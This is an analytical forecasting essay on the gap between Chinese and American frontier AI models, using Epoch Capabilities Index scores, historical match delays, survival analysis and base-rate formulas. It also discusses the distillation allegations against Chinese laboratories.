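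Epoch AI and AISI cover different skills, so one gap can grow while the other shrinks. Four models from the summer and early autumn of 2025 show how the open–closed gap differs from the one between China and America, with their scores in Epoch AI's later edition:

| | Open weights | Closed |
|---|---|---|
| American | gpt-oss-120b, 140.79 | GPT-5, 150.00 |
| Chinese | Qwen3-235B-Thinking, 145.81 | Qwen3-Max, 144.94 |

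The closed model leads by 9 points among these American models, while the open model is slightly ahead among the Chinese ones, although Qwen3-Max's score is very uncertain. If Alibaba had kept Qwen3-235B-Thinking closed, China's best score would not have changed, but the best open score in the table would have fallen by 5 points.

The two gaps are equal on any day when the best open model is Chinese and the best Chinese model is open. That was often so in 2026, when Moonshot and Z.ai published the weights of their leading models. However, Epoch AI's own table casts doubt on the inference that China was four months behind that year. Kimi K2.6's score falls between those of GPT-5, from August 2025, and Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, so by the bracket method it was 5.0 to 8.4 months behind on the day of its release. Epoch AI probably matched models differently for its average, or stronger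 open models shortened the lag at other times. Until that is clear, a forecaster should calculate China's lag from Chinese models.

### What the distillation allegations establish

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to obtain answers from Claude. Anthropic said it identified the companies through network addresses, account data that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and other traces. DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, which produces training data for a reasoning model.

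Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) followed in September with much larger numbers and accused seven Chinese laboratories of further campaigns.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude, February report | Exchanges with Claude, September report |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July |
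| MiniMax | over 13 million | no comparable count |
| Alibaba | not among the accused | over 151 million, May to July |

Anthropic said that Alibaba used the reasoning it collected to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. Anthropic also accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly passing some of their customers' requests to Claude and keeping at least some of the answers for training.

OpenAI had made similar complaints. In a February memo, it accused DeepSeek and others of taking capabilities through "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines", according to Yusuf Mahmood's written testimony to a US House committee.

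On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). CyberScoop quotes the agencies as calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy. The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the distillation campaigns but did not claim that it had directed them.

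Beijing replied that distillation was common in the industry and that Washington's accusations were unfounded, The Korea Times reported. Distillation is common, but that doesn't answer the charge of fake accounts. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment on the advisory, and Moonshot had made no statement about an earlier accusation against Kimi K3, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*.

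Chinese developers very likely obtained a large amount of text from Claude. Anthropic can see its own traffic, and the agencies' description agrees with the company's. But Anthropic competes with these developers and has cited distillation in arguing for export controls. Outsiders have not been able to check its counts or how it traced the accounts to particular laboratories.

There is less evidence that Kimi K3 was distilled from an American model. In July Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, said that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 to build it. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reported that researchers saw a lack of evidence for this, and that some pointed to the model's own technical innovations. Fable 5 came out only 37 days before Moonshot announced Kimi K3, too late for most of the training of such a large model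 but early enough for some final tuning. Such tuning is plausible, because MiniMax had redirected almost half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. Moonshot could have used older Claude models for much longer.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that Kimi K3 introduced itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. This suggests that the training data included text from Claude, but it doesn't show how the text got there, since many of Claude's answers circulate on the internet.

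The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers another clue about whether Kimi K3 learned mainly from Claude's answers. Kimi K3 is good at general tasks but weaker at cyberattacks. A model trained on Claude's answers would show the same pattern, because Claude blocks requests for advanced cyberattacks. But Moonshot may instead have given cyber skills a low priority.

### How much distillation helped

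The number of exchanges is a poor guide to the benefit. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek needed only about 4 billion tokens to transfer much of R1's reasoning into smaller models. Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, has suggested that an exchange with Claude contains 10,000 tokens. At that length, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would total about 1.5 trillion tokens, almost 400 times what DeepSeek needed. Alibaba wouldn't have used all of that text, and much of it would have been repetitive, but a small fraction would have been enough for a similar exercise.

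Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a developer match a broad range of capabilities with several times less compute, though not ten times less, but it considers the evidence patchy. The saving was more than a hundredfold on one mathematics test and only severalfold on a science test, so it depends heavily on what the developer wants the model to do.

Epoch AI's table puts the training compute of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 at about an eleventh of GPT-5's, and Kimi K2.5 came within 2 points of GPT-5's score less than six months later. The GPT-5 figure is speculative, but Moonshot probably used much less compute. Distillation, published methods and Moonshot's own research could each account for part of the difference. To isolate the effect of distillation, Moonshot would have to train the same model again without any text from Claude and compare the scores. Nobody has published such a test for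 a leading Chinese model, so any claim that distillation explains a particular number of months is a guess.

### Can a distilling follower take the lead?

A follower that only distils has to train its own model after the leader has finished. Epoch AI gives three months as an example of how long that might take, and the leader keeps improving in the meantime. The distilled model also tends to be weaker than the original. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into a model with 32 billion parameters, the score on GPQA Diamond fell from 71.5% to 62.1%, and with 1.5 billion parameters it fell to 33.8%. Epoch AI considers three ways to save compute, and only developing better methods and data faster than the leader offers a chance of overtaking it, while the other two mainly help a follower catch up.

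That is a strong argument about pure distillation, but it doesn't show that a company that distils can never lead. Part of the loss in DeepSeek's experiment came from using smaller student models, and Kimi K3 is large, with 2.8 trillion parameters.

Students can also learn from selected answers. Suppose a teacher solves a hard problem in 30% of its attempts. If a developer asks ten times, the chance of at least one correct answer is 1 − 0.7^10, or 97%. When a computer can check the answers, the developer can train the student on only the correct ones. The student may then solve such problems more often than the teacher does in a single attempt.

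A follower can also combine teachers. The American agencies allege that DeepSeek used Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok. If one teacher scores 80% in coding and 60% in mathematics, and another has the opposite scores, each averages 70%. A student that learns each subject from the better teacher, losing 5 points in each, averages 75%.

Models are rarely trained by distillation alone. Epoch AI, citing Lambert, notes that strong reasoning usually also requires large-scale reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own attempts and can surpass its teacher. If Kratsios is right that Kimi K3 was distilled from Fable 5, a student has already surpassed its teacher in a narrow field, because Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 on Arena's front-end coding leaderboard.

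No Chinese model has yet done this across the ECI as a whole. Distillation makes a fixed target much easier to reach, since last year's best model can serve as a teacher this year. Under the strict wording, a Chinese model must lead, so a forecaster should look for signs of better methods or more compute.

### What American secrecy hides

American companies publish few of their methods, which makes originality hard to compare. OpenAI or Google may have used something like GRPO before DeepSeek published it, and they may have adopted DeepSeek's MLA without saying so. Epoch AI notes that ideas travel in both directions and that large laboratories follow the published literature.

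Secrecy can also hide how quickly an idea spreads. Epoch AI passes on a rumour that Anthropic re-created reasoning models within about two weeks of o1's announcement. OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time earlier, so the announcement date doesn't show when the work began.

The adoption test therefore favours developers that publish, many of which are Chinese. It can show that a Chinese method influenced others, but not that China invents more than America. Who released a capability first is easier to verify, but that test favours developers that can afford the largest training runs. A question writer who cares about research should use the adoption test and treat the result as a judgement on published work only.

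### Wording the two questions

The following wordings keep output and research apart:

- **Output:** The loose ECI wording from earlier, which sets the best American score of 1 January as a fixed target.
- **Original research:** During the year, at least two organisations outside China release models whose technical reports credit a method that a Chinese developer was first to publish, no more than 24 months before the release. An improvement to a foreign method counts if the reports credit the Chinese version.

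The research wording requires two organisations so that a single odd case can't decide the answer, and it sets a time limit so that one success can't settle the question every year. The rule for improvements determines how cases such as Muon count. An allegation of distillation doesn't affect either answer, so the question writer doesn't have to rule on a claim that outsiders can't check.

| Question | 2025 | 2026, as of early December |
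|---|---|---|
| Output | Yes | Yes on Kimi K3's preliminary score |
| Original research | Yes, through GRPO | Not yet settled |
| A Chinese model sets an ECI record | No | No |

Magistral and Olmo 3 satisfy the research wording for 2025 because Mistral and the Allen Institute released them 16 and 21 months after DeepSeek published GRPO, within the 24-month limit. GRPO passed that limit in February 2026, so a Yes for most of 2026 requires a newer method. Moonshot's changes to Muon are an obvious candidate, but someone would have to find two technical reports that credit them.

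## How long earlier gaps took to close

Between September 2024 and November 2025, eight American models each set a new record on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Chinese developers have since matched all eight, with delays of four to nine and a half months. For a wider set of famous American firsts, the delay ranged from less than four months to more than two years. The delays varied partly because some of the work was harder and partly because people used different standards for what counted as a match.

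### Ten American firsts

Each delay in the table runs from the day an American company announced or released its model to the day a Chinese developer announced or released one that met the test in the last column.

| American first | Chinese match | Months | What counts as a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 28 May 2020 | GLM-130B, August 2022 | 26 | A researcher judged it probably better |
| DALL-E, 5 January 2021 | CogView, 26 May 2021 | 4.6 | Better image score in its developers' own test |
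| ChatGPT, 30 November 2022 | Ernie Bot, 16 March 2023 | 3.5 | Launch of a similar chatbot |
| GPT-4, 14 March 2023 | First Chinese model to pass it, May 2024 | 14 | Higher ECI score |
| Sora, 15 February 2024 | Kling, 6 June 2024 | 3.7 | Videos of similar length and quality, by its developer's account |
| o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, 20 January 2025 | 4.3 | Similar or better results in mathematics and coding |
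| o3, 16 April 2025 | Kimi K2.5, 27 January 2026 | 9.4 | Higher ECI score |
| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | Kimi K2.6, 20 April 2026 | 8.4 | Higher ECI score |
| GPT-5.2, 11 December 2025 | GLM-5.2, 16 June 2026 | 6.1 | CAISI found similar overall capability |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 7 April 2026 | None established by early December | 8 so far | ECI score of about 161 |

The three gaps in the table with the weakest tests are among the four that closed fastest. CogView, an image generator from Tsinghua University, beat DALL-E on a measure that compares the statistics of generated images with those of real ones, but CogView's own developers ran the comparison. Baidu showed Ernie Bot to invited users in March 2023 and opened it to everyone on 31 August, nine months after ChatGPT's launch. That release showed that Baidu had a chatbot but did not test whether it was as good as ChatGPT.

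OpenAI published the first videos from its video generator, Sora, in February 2024 but did not release the model to the public until December. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, let users try its own video generator, Kling, in June. Kling therefore came almost four months after Sora by date of announcement, but six months before it by date of public access.

Huawei and its partners published PanGu-α in April 2021, with up to 200 billion parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion. They did not show that it performed as well as GPT-3, but some people would count it as a match because of its size, which would cut the delay from 26 months to 11.

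The evidence for DeepSeek-R1 is stronger. The Next Web (2026) reports that, according to Stanford University's AI Index, R1 briefly matched the best American model in February 2025. The American lead on the index's chosen measure was still 1.7% that month, so "matched" meant very close. In November 2024, DeepSeek had already claimed that a preview version of R1 performed at o1-preview's level on two mathematics tests. If that claim is accurate, DeepSeek took just over two months to match o1-preview on those tests.

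Kimi K2.5 scored 148.22 in the later edition of Epoch AI's table, passing o3's 147.27. Epoch also raised DeepSeek-V3.2's score to 146.46 in that edition, less than a point below o3. Epoch treats scores within one point as equal, so V3.2 had already matched o3 on 1 December 2025, seven and a half months after o3's release.

The date for GPT-5 is better supported. Z.ai's GLM-5.1 missed GPT-5's score by 0.06 points on 7 April 2026, and Kimi K2.6 passed it 13 days later. CAISI, which uses different tests, found DeepSeek V4 Pro similar to GPT-5 in the same month. The two measures differ slightly for GPT-5.2, which GLM-5.2 matched on CAISI's tests in June and Kimi K3 passed on the preliminary ECI in July.

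It is unclear whether any Chinese model has matched Claude Mythos Preview. scaling01 put Mythos Preview's ECI score at about 161, well above Kimi K3's 155.5. The Business Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in challenge to US rivals* reports that Alibaba said in November that its Qwen4-Max had beaten Claude Fable 5.1, a newer Anthropic model, on coding benchmarks. This is Alibaba's own claim, and it covers only coding.

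The December estimates of the overall lag also disagree on whether Chinese models had matched Mythos Preview. If they were six and a half months behind, as 80,000 Hours estimated, they had reached the level of the American models on sale in mid-May, which scored slightly below Mythos Preview. Raschka's estimate of a 93-day lag for Kimi K3.1 Pro would put that model past Mythos Preview. It is safer to treat this gap as open until a Chinese model has an ECI score of about 161.

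### How GPT-3 spread

GPT-3 took longer to match than any other model in the table, and it is also the case researchers know most about. Ben Cottier's 2022 study for Rethink Priorities, *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, covers nine language models, including GPT-3. It estimates when each was ready, how much compute it used, what that compute cost, how many people built it and how it compared with GPT-3. Seven of the nine were similar to GPT-3 in design and at least about as capable.

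Cottier found that DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months after GPT-3's publication, and that Meta released OPT-175B, a deliberate copy of GPT-3, after 23 months. He counted a model as a copy only if it had an identical architecture and scored within 2% of the original on the same benchmarks.

The seven-month gap ends in December 2020, when DeepMind produced Gopher. DeepMind published its paper a year later, so outsiders who relied on announcements would have measured a delay of 18 months. Cottier estimated that Gopher's paper could have appeared nine months earlier and GPT-3's four months earlier. He thought both companies had waited partly to delay wide access to a powerful model. The delays in the table also combine the time developers needed with the time they chose to wait.

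Cottier concluded that other developers were slow to build models like GPT-3 mainly because they lacked compute and, to a lesser extent, people who knew how to train such large models. Data and ideas were much smaller obstacles, since data was cheap by comparison and most of the ideas were public. Google and DeepMind were exceptions, because they had the chips and the engineers but had not realised how useful a model like GPT-3 would be. Publicity about GPT-3 sped up its imitators more than sponsored compute or free software for training large models did.

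Waiting also made the work much cheaper. Cottier estimated that compute, including failed attempts and preliminary experiments, cost $49 million for GPT-3 and $6 million for OPT-175B two years later. Part of the saving came from a newer Nvidia chip that could be up to six times as efficient. A follower with little money may therefore do better to start late, so a longer gap does not necessarily mean that the follower lacks skill.

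Cottier thought that GLM-130B, which Tsinghua University and Z.ai developed, was probably better than GPT-3. It appeared 26 months after GPT-3 but only about three months after Meta's OPT-175B, so Meta had taken almost as long. That delay is a poor guide to a Chinese delay in 2027, because nobody now needs to be persuaded that large language models are useful.

### Gaps that are still open

The nine closed gaps in the table lasted 8.9 months on average. Averages like this are usually too short because they include recent gaps only if those gaps closed quickly. For example, the gap that Mythos Preview opened in April 2026 could have been included by early December only if it had closed within eight months.

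In the same table, counting only the gaps that had closed by the end of 2025 gives a misleadingly high share. Six had closed by then, four of them within six months, or 67%. The gaps for o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 were still open, and all three eventually took more than six months, so the correct share was four out of nine, or 44%.

Medical researchers have the same problem when a study ends while some of its patients are still alive. They often use the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which counts each open case for as long as it has been observed and then drops it:

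S(t) = the product of (1 − d/n) over every closing time up to t

S(t) is the share of gaps still open after t months. For each closing time, n is the number of gaps open and under observation just before that time, and d is the number that closed at that time. Using the information available at the end of 2025, this method estimates that 50% of gaps closed within six months, which is much closer than 67% to the eventual figure of 44%.

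For early December 2026, the calculation starts with ten gaps. Five closed within 6.1 months, leaving 50% open. The Mythos Preview gap drops out at eight months, so four gaps remain under observation. One of them closed after 8.4 months, lowering the open share to 50% × 3/4, or 37.5%. One of the remaining three closed after 9.4 months, lowering it to 25%. The estimated share closed within a year is therefore 75%. Ignoring the Mythos Preview gap altogether would give 78%, so the correction is small when only one gap in ten is open.

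No outside judge supports the matches for DALL-E, ChatGPT and Sora, so the next table also gives the result without them. The brackets show 95% confidence intervals from Greenwood's formula, which is standard for Kaplan–Meier estimates.

| Time since the American first | Share matched, all ten firsts | Share matched, seven firsts with an outside judge |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 40% (17% to 75%) | 14% (2% to 67%) |
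| 12 months | 75% (45% to 96%) | 64% (30% to 95%) |
| 18 months | 88% (58% to 99%) | 82% (46% to 99%) |

The choice of judge matters most at six months, where it moves the estimate from 40% to 14%. At 12 months the two columns are much closer, but the intervals are too wide to rule out much. Treating Mythos Preview as matched in November would raise the 12-month share for all ten firsts from 75% to 80%. Accepting PanGu-α as the match for GPT-3 would raise it to 88%. The real uncertainty is larger than the intervals show, because they don't cover doubts about whether or when a model was matched.

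### Firsts chosen by a rule

Choosing American firsts from memory probably makes Chinese developers look faster than they are. People tend to remember these firsts together with the Chinese models that followed them, so a first with no well-known Chinese follower is much less likely to be listed. Kling is in the table because observers compared it with Sora. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 is missing, and its best-known follower came from an American university.

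Epoch AI's table from December 2025 shows eight American models that set a new ECI record between September 2024, when reasoning models appeared, and November 2025. The match for each is the first Chinese model known to have scored at least as high. All eight records are more than a year old, so the share of gaps that closed within a year can be calculated without correcting for gaps that are still open.

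| Chinese model | American records it matched | Months |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 20 January 2025 | o1-mini | 4.3 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking, 25 July 2025 | o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2 and 4.0 |
| Kimi K2.5, 27 January 2026 | o3 and Grok 4 | 9.4 and 6.6 |
| Kimi K2.6, 20 April 2026 | GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro | 8.4 and 6.4 |
| Kimi K3, 16 July 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro | 7.9 |

Two of the eight gaps closed within six months and all eight within a year. The average was 6.8 months, close to the seven-month lag that Epoch AI found by a different method. Kimi K3's score is preliminary, but even the low end of its interval, 153.87, is above the 153.45 that Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro. The list of records also depends on the edition, and a later one from Epoch AI includes o3-pro, which would add a ninth case.

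All eight gaps closed within a year, but eight cases are too few to rule out a substantial chance of failure. If the cases were independent and each had a 31% chance of not closing within a year, all eight would still close in time about once in 20 tries. The cases are not independent, because only five Chinese releases closed all eight gaps. With five cases, the same calculation gives a 45% chance of failure per case.

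For a forecast about 2027, these eight records are still better evidence than the ten famous firsts. They all use the same measure, nobody picked them for their fame, and they all come from the period of reasoning models. The two slowest of the famous firsts, GPT-3 and GPT-4, come from an earlier period, when far fewer companies could train a leading model.

### Why some gaps closed quickly

A Chinese developer can move faster when it knows the method. OpenAI described the training behind ChatGPT in its InstructGPT paper ten months before it released the chatbot. Before Sora came out, researchers had published its main idea, which was to combine the Transformer design with diffusion, a way of generating images by gradually removing noise. OpenAI kept GPT-4's size, data and training method secret, and it took 14 months for a Chinese model to match it.

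However, OpenAI also kept o1-preview's training recipe secret, and DeepSeek matched that model in only about four months. Adding reasoning took relatively little extra compute. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used 3.4 × 10^24 calculations to train its V3 model and 4.0 × 10^24 in total for R1, which it built on the same base, an increase of about a sixth. By contrast, GPT-4 took almost 70 times as much compute as GPT-3, so a developer that had only just caught up with GPT-3 still needed far more compute to match GPT-4.

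Interconnects draws a similar distinction between the two Chinese models that caused the most excitement. R1 came from a laboratory that switched to reasoning models faster than many American companies did, while Kimi K3 came from scaling up known methods, which needs far more chips. Qian argues that a shortage of advanced chips and memory is what now limits Chinese developers, and that plentiful electricity cannot make up for it. She adds that the shortage leaves their researchers less free to try new ideas.

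Qian also cites an estimate that post-training, the stage that includes reinforcement learning, will account for 55% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute by late 2026, up from about 5% in early 2024. It may therefore be hard to repeat what R1 did in adding reasoning inexpensively, because American companies now spend much more on post-training.

Public tests also help followers. OpenAI presented o1-preview's progress with results in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, so DeepSeek knew what to aim for and could measure its own progress. scaling01 suggests that catching up is easier than leading, partly because followers have the frontier to guide them, and that developers can easily train for well-known public tests. Some apparently fast matches may therefore cover only a narrow range of abilities, as with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

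Ten cases are too few to separate these causes. Three of the four fastest matches were also judged by the weakest tests, so they may look fast only because the standard was low. R1 is the only match in under six months supported by an outside judge. It needed only modest compute, and a computer could check its answers. A forecaster who expects another match that fast should be able to say which of those conditions will hold again.

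### A comparison with supercomputers

The TOP500 list has ranked the world's most powerful supercomputers twice a year since June 1993, using LINPACK, a test of how quickly a machine solves a large system of linear equations. In the 36th edition, in November 2010, Tianhe-1A became the first Chinese machine to top the list. It reached 2.57 petaflops (a petaflop is a million billion calculations per second), against 1.76 for the American machine in second place.

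This list also had a fixed target to match: one petaflop, which the American machine Roadrunner was the first to pass, in June 2008. China's Nebulae passed it two years later, on the list of June 2010, and Tianhe-1A took the lead five months after that. A Japanese machine took first place in June 2011. Chinese machines returned to the top in June 2013 and stayed there until an American one replaced them in June 2018.

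The fact that no Chinese model has ever led the ECI should not carry too much weight in a forecast. By early 2010, the TOP500 had gone much longer without a Chinese leader, and a Chinese supercomputer took first place later that year.

The history of the TOP500 is a much weaker guide to how long an AI gap should last. A government can take first place on that list by paying for one very large machine, and the test stays the same from year to year. AI developers also need chips for experiments, and their benchmarks keep changing. But they can distil a rival's model, which makes catching up easier than it is in supercomputing.

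Access to chips makes the comparison even harder to apply. Tianhe-1A ran on processors from Intel and Nvidia, which China could then buy freely. In 2015 the US government blocked Intel from supplying chips to upgrade Tianhe-2, the Chinese machine that led the list at the time. A year later Sunway TaihuLight, which used processors designed in China, took first place. Export controls did not keep China from leading on this one measure, though a single state-funded machine needs far fewer chips than several competing AI companies.

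## Counting the years under each definition

Chinese developers have matched many American ECI records within a year, but no Chinese model has set a record. The base rate for "comparable" AI can therefore be close to one or close to zero, depending on whether the forecaster counts matching a record within a year or requires setting one.

The table below applies ten definitions to every year since 2023, when the ECI data begin. "Yes" means the event happened at some point in the year, and "Disputed" means the answer depends on which reasonable method or scope is used. The 2026 entries run to early December.

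| Definition | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Years with a Yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Chinese model sets the ECI record (strict wording) | No | No | No | No | 0 |
| Sole first place on Arena's general text board | No | No | No | No | 0 |
| Middle wording | No | Disputed | No | No | 0 or 1 |
| ECI lag of at most three months | No | Disputed | Disputed | No | 0 to 2 |
| Top three on Arena's general text board | No | No | Yes | No | 1 |
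| First place on a specialised Arena board | No | No | Disputed | Yes | 1 or 2 |
| Within 3% on a broad public measure | No | Disputed | Yes | Yes | 2 or 3 |
| ECI lag of at most six months | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| ECI lag of at most 12 months | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 4 |
| Loose wording | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 4 |

### Evidence for the Arena rows

State of AI found that no Chinese model had taken and held first place on the general board by July 2026. For the months since then, IT之家's *Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜* (2026) is one of a series of weekly summaries from a Chinese technology site. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was the best Chinese model in each of these four weeks:

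| Week in 2026 | Kimi K3's rank | Kimi K3's score | Leader's score | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 August to 6 September | 12 | 1,489 | 1,507 | 18 |
| 12 to 18 October | 16 | 1,488 | 1,525 | 37 |
| 9 to 15 November | 20 | 1,487 | 1,526 | 39 |
| 23 to 29 November | 22 | 1,488 | 1,527 | 39 |

Kimi K3's score hardly changed, but the model fell ten places because American companies kept adding stronger ones. The 39-point gap in late November equals the one Stanford's AI Index found in March.

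The only Yes in the top-three row comes from DeepSeek's R1, in January 2025. The Noes for 2023 and 2024 are less well documented. In 2023, the best Chinese model on the ECI was Yi-34B, from the start-up 01.AI. It scored 8.5 points lower than GPT-4. In October 2024, the same company's Yi-Lightning reached sixth place on Arena.

The No for 2026 depends partly on how Arena ranks models. When R1 came third, the ranking rule allowed for margins of error. Under that rule, Kimi K3 would have been eighth in mid-October instead of 16th. IT之家 reported in July that it had entered the top ten in its first week. New models have few votes and therefore wide margins of error, so the old rule might have put it in the top three that week, which would raise the count from one year to two.

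Kimi K3 also took first place on Arena's front-end coding board that week, so the specialised row is marked Yes. The entry for 2025 depends on whether image generators count as frontier AI. Tencent's HunyuanImage 3.0 led Arena's text-to-image board in October 2025, but no Chinese language model had led the coding board before Kimi K3.

### Evidence for the ECI and percentage rows

The ledger lists each lag as of the Chinese model's release date, when the lag is shortest. As before, we can count each lag from the American record just above the Chinese score or from the one just below it.

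For 2023, the relevant model is Yi-34B, whose chat version came out on 22 November. In Epoch AI's table from December 2025, it scores 117.3, just above GPT-3.5 Turbo's 116.6 and well below GPT-4's 125.8. It came out 8.3 months after GPT-4 and 11.7 months after ChatGPT, which first ran on GPT-3.5. Both lags are between six and 12 months. Yi-34B also meets the loose wording, though by less than a point.

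In 2024, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B was about four months behind by either count, so the year qualifies in the six-month row. Whether it qualifies in the three-month row depends on how the lag is counted for DeepSeek-V3, which came out on 26 December and scored 136.51 points, just above o1-mini's 136.44. V3 was 3.4 months behind o1-mini but nine days behind o1, the next American record. The nine-day lag is misleadingly short, since o1 scored almost six points more than V3.

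The middle wording depends on the same comparison. o1-mini held the American record 90 days before V3's release, so V3 passes by 0.07 points. However, Epoch AI's table lists one score for both the original V3 and its March 2025 update. If that score came from the update, the original V3 may not have passed in 2024.

The dispute over whether a Chinese model came within three months in 2025 is about R1, which was either 1.1 or 4.3 months behind. R1 does not meet the middle definition, which also requires a Chinese model to match the leading American model as of 1 January. Qwen3-235B-Thinking matched that model in July but missed the 90-day limit by ten days.

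The six-month row for 2026 was borderline until July. In Epoch AI's June edition, the strongest Chinese model was Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, with 153.19 points. It came out six months and one day after Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.43. Kimi K3's preliminary score then reduced the lag to between 4.4 and 5.3 months, which is short enough for a Yes at six months but not at three.

The 3% row begins with MMLU, a general knowledge test. *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (Qian and Liu, 2025) cites a gap between the best American and Chinese models of 17.5 percentage points in 2023 and 0.3 by early 2024. Stanford's AI Index gave the 0.3 figure for the end of 2024, which is more plausible, but the 2024 entry is the same either way. That entry is disputed because MMLU was close to saturation and because Arena's gap had been 9.3% in January 2024. Arena's gap was under 3% in early 2025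 and again in 2026.

### From counts to probabilities

Taking the raw share of years would give a probability of 0% for the first row and 100% for the last. Four years can't justify that much certainty in either direction. Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession, from the 18th century, gives more moderate figures:

probability = (k + 1) / (n + 2)

Here n is the number of years and k is the number with a Yes. The formula assumes that every annual probability from 0% to 100% was equally likely before there was any data. It has the same effect as adding two imaginary years to the record, one Yes and one No.

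A version that follows from the work of the statistician Harold Jeffreys adds only half a Yes and half a No:

probability = (k + ½) / (n + 1)

Jeffreys' starting assumption gives more weight to probabilities near 0% and 100% than Laplace's does, so its estimates move towards those extremes faster. If none of the four years is a Yes, Laplace's rule gives 1/6 (17%) and Jeffreys' gives 0.5/5 (10%). If all four are, they give 5/6 (83%) and 4.5/5 (90%).

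| Years with a Yes, out of four | Laplace | Jeffreys | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 10% | 0% to 60% |
| 1 | 33% | 30% | 1% to 81% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 7% to 93% |
| 3 | 67% | 70% | 19% to 99% |
| 4 | 83% | 90% | 40% to 100% |

The last column shows that four years of data leave the annual chance of a Chinese lead very uncertain. If a Chinese model had a 30% chance of taking the lead each year, four years without a Chinese lead would still happen about 24% of the time (0.7^4 ≈ 0.24). Even an annual chance of 60% is just within the interval.

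The choice between the two formulas matters most for the rows with no Yes, where Laplace's figure is almost twice Jeffreys'. Nothing in the ledger shows which is right. Counting alone would bring the estimate down to 5% after nine years without a Yes under Jeffreys' rule, and after 18 under Laplace's. Anyone who gives a Chinese ECI record in 2027 a 3% chance must therefore be relying on something besides the count, such as China's shortage of chips.

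### Most disagreements are about which row to read

By Jeffreys' rule, the same four years of Chinese AI give a base rate of 10% under the definition in the top row and 90% under the one in the bottom row. Only five of the ledger's 40 entries are disputed, so two people who use the same definition will rarely disagree about what has happened. If they use different definitions, they can reach opposite conclusions without either making a mistake.

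The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reports that in July 2026 Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote a report entitled "China has caught up in frontier AI". He argued that Kimi K3 had overturned the conventional wisdom of a six-to-eight-month lag. According to State of AI that same month, no Chinese model had yet taken and held first place.

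Good evidence supported both views. Kimi K3 was less than two months behind American AI on the Artificial Analysis index, where Counterpoint Research (2026) gave its score as 57, but more than four months behind on the ECI. Fedasiuk's claim would change the three-month row from No to Yes only if that row used a different index.

One set of results can support several answers. In Moonshot's own published results on 35 benchmarks, scaling01 counted 30 wins for Kimi K3 over Claude Opus 4.8, 19 over GPT-5.6 Sol and 12 over Claude Fable 5. If "comparable" means winning on more than half the benchmarks, Kimi K3 was comparable to OpenAI's best public model but not to Anthropic's.

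A forecaster who has to answer a question with no definition can weight the rows by how likely a judge is to use each one. If the strict, middle and loose wordings are equally likely, and we count the disputed middle year as half a Yes, Jeffreys' rule gives 10%, 20% and 90%. The average, 40%, is a reasonable answer to the vague question but a poor forecast under any of the three wordings, so asking what the question means is better.

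### Starting later, counting quarters and following trends

The count could arguably start in 2024, because when GPT-4 came out in March 2023, Chinese developers had only just begun to build competitors to ChatGPT. Leaving out 2023 changes the six-month row from three years out of four to three out of three, and raises its probability from 70% to 88% by Jeffreys' rule. The probability for the zero rows also rises, from 10% to 13%, but only because there is one fewer year of evidence against a Yes.

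Counting quarters instead of years adds no evidence, because 16 quarters without a Yes are the same record as four years without one. Treating the current quarter as complete, Laplace's rule gives a 1/18, or 5.6%, chance of a Yes in a single quarter. The chance of at least one Yes in four quarters is then 1 − (1 − 0.056)^4, or about 20%, slightly more than the 17% from counting years. Jeffreys' rule gives 11% instead of 10%. The upper end of the confidence interval stays at 60% a year.

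Counting quarters instead of years is more misleading in rows that contain both answers, because it makes the share of Yes answers look more precise than it is. If quarters were independent, a Yes in 12 of 16 quarters would be twice as precise as a Yes in three of four years, because quadrupling the number of independent cases halves the standard error of a share. But successive quarters are not independent. GPT-4 led the ECI for about a year, so one release largely decided four quarters, and Kimi K3 was China's best model on Arena in both the third and fourth quarters of 2026.

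Statisticians often adjust for this with an approximate formula:

effective number of cases = n × (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

Here ρ (rho) is the correlation between one quarter's result and the next. With an illustrative ρ of 0.5, 16 quarters would provide about as much information as five independent ones. Years overlap much less, but they are not fully independent either.

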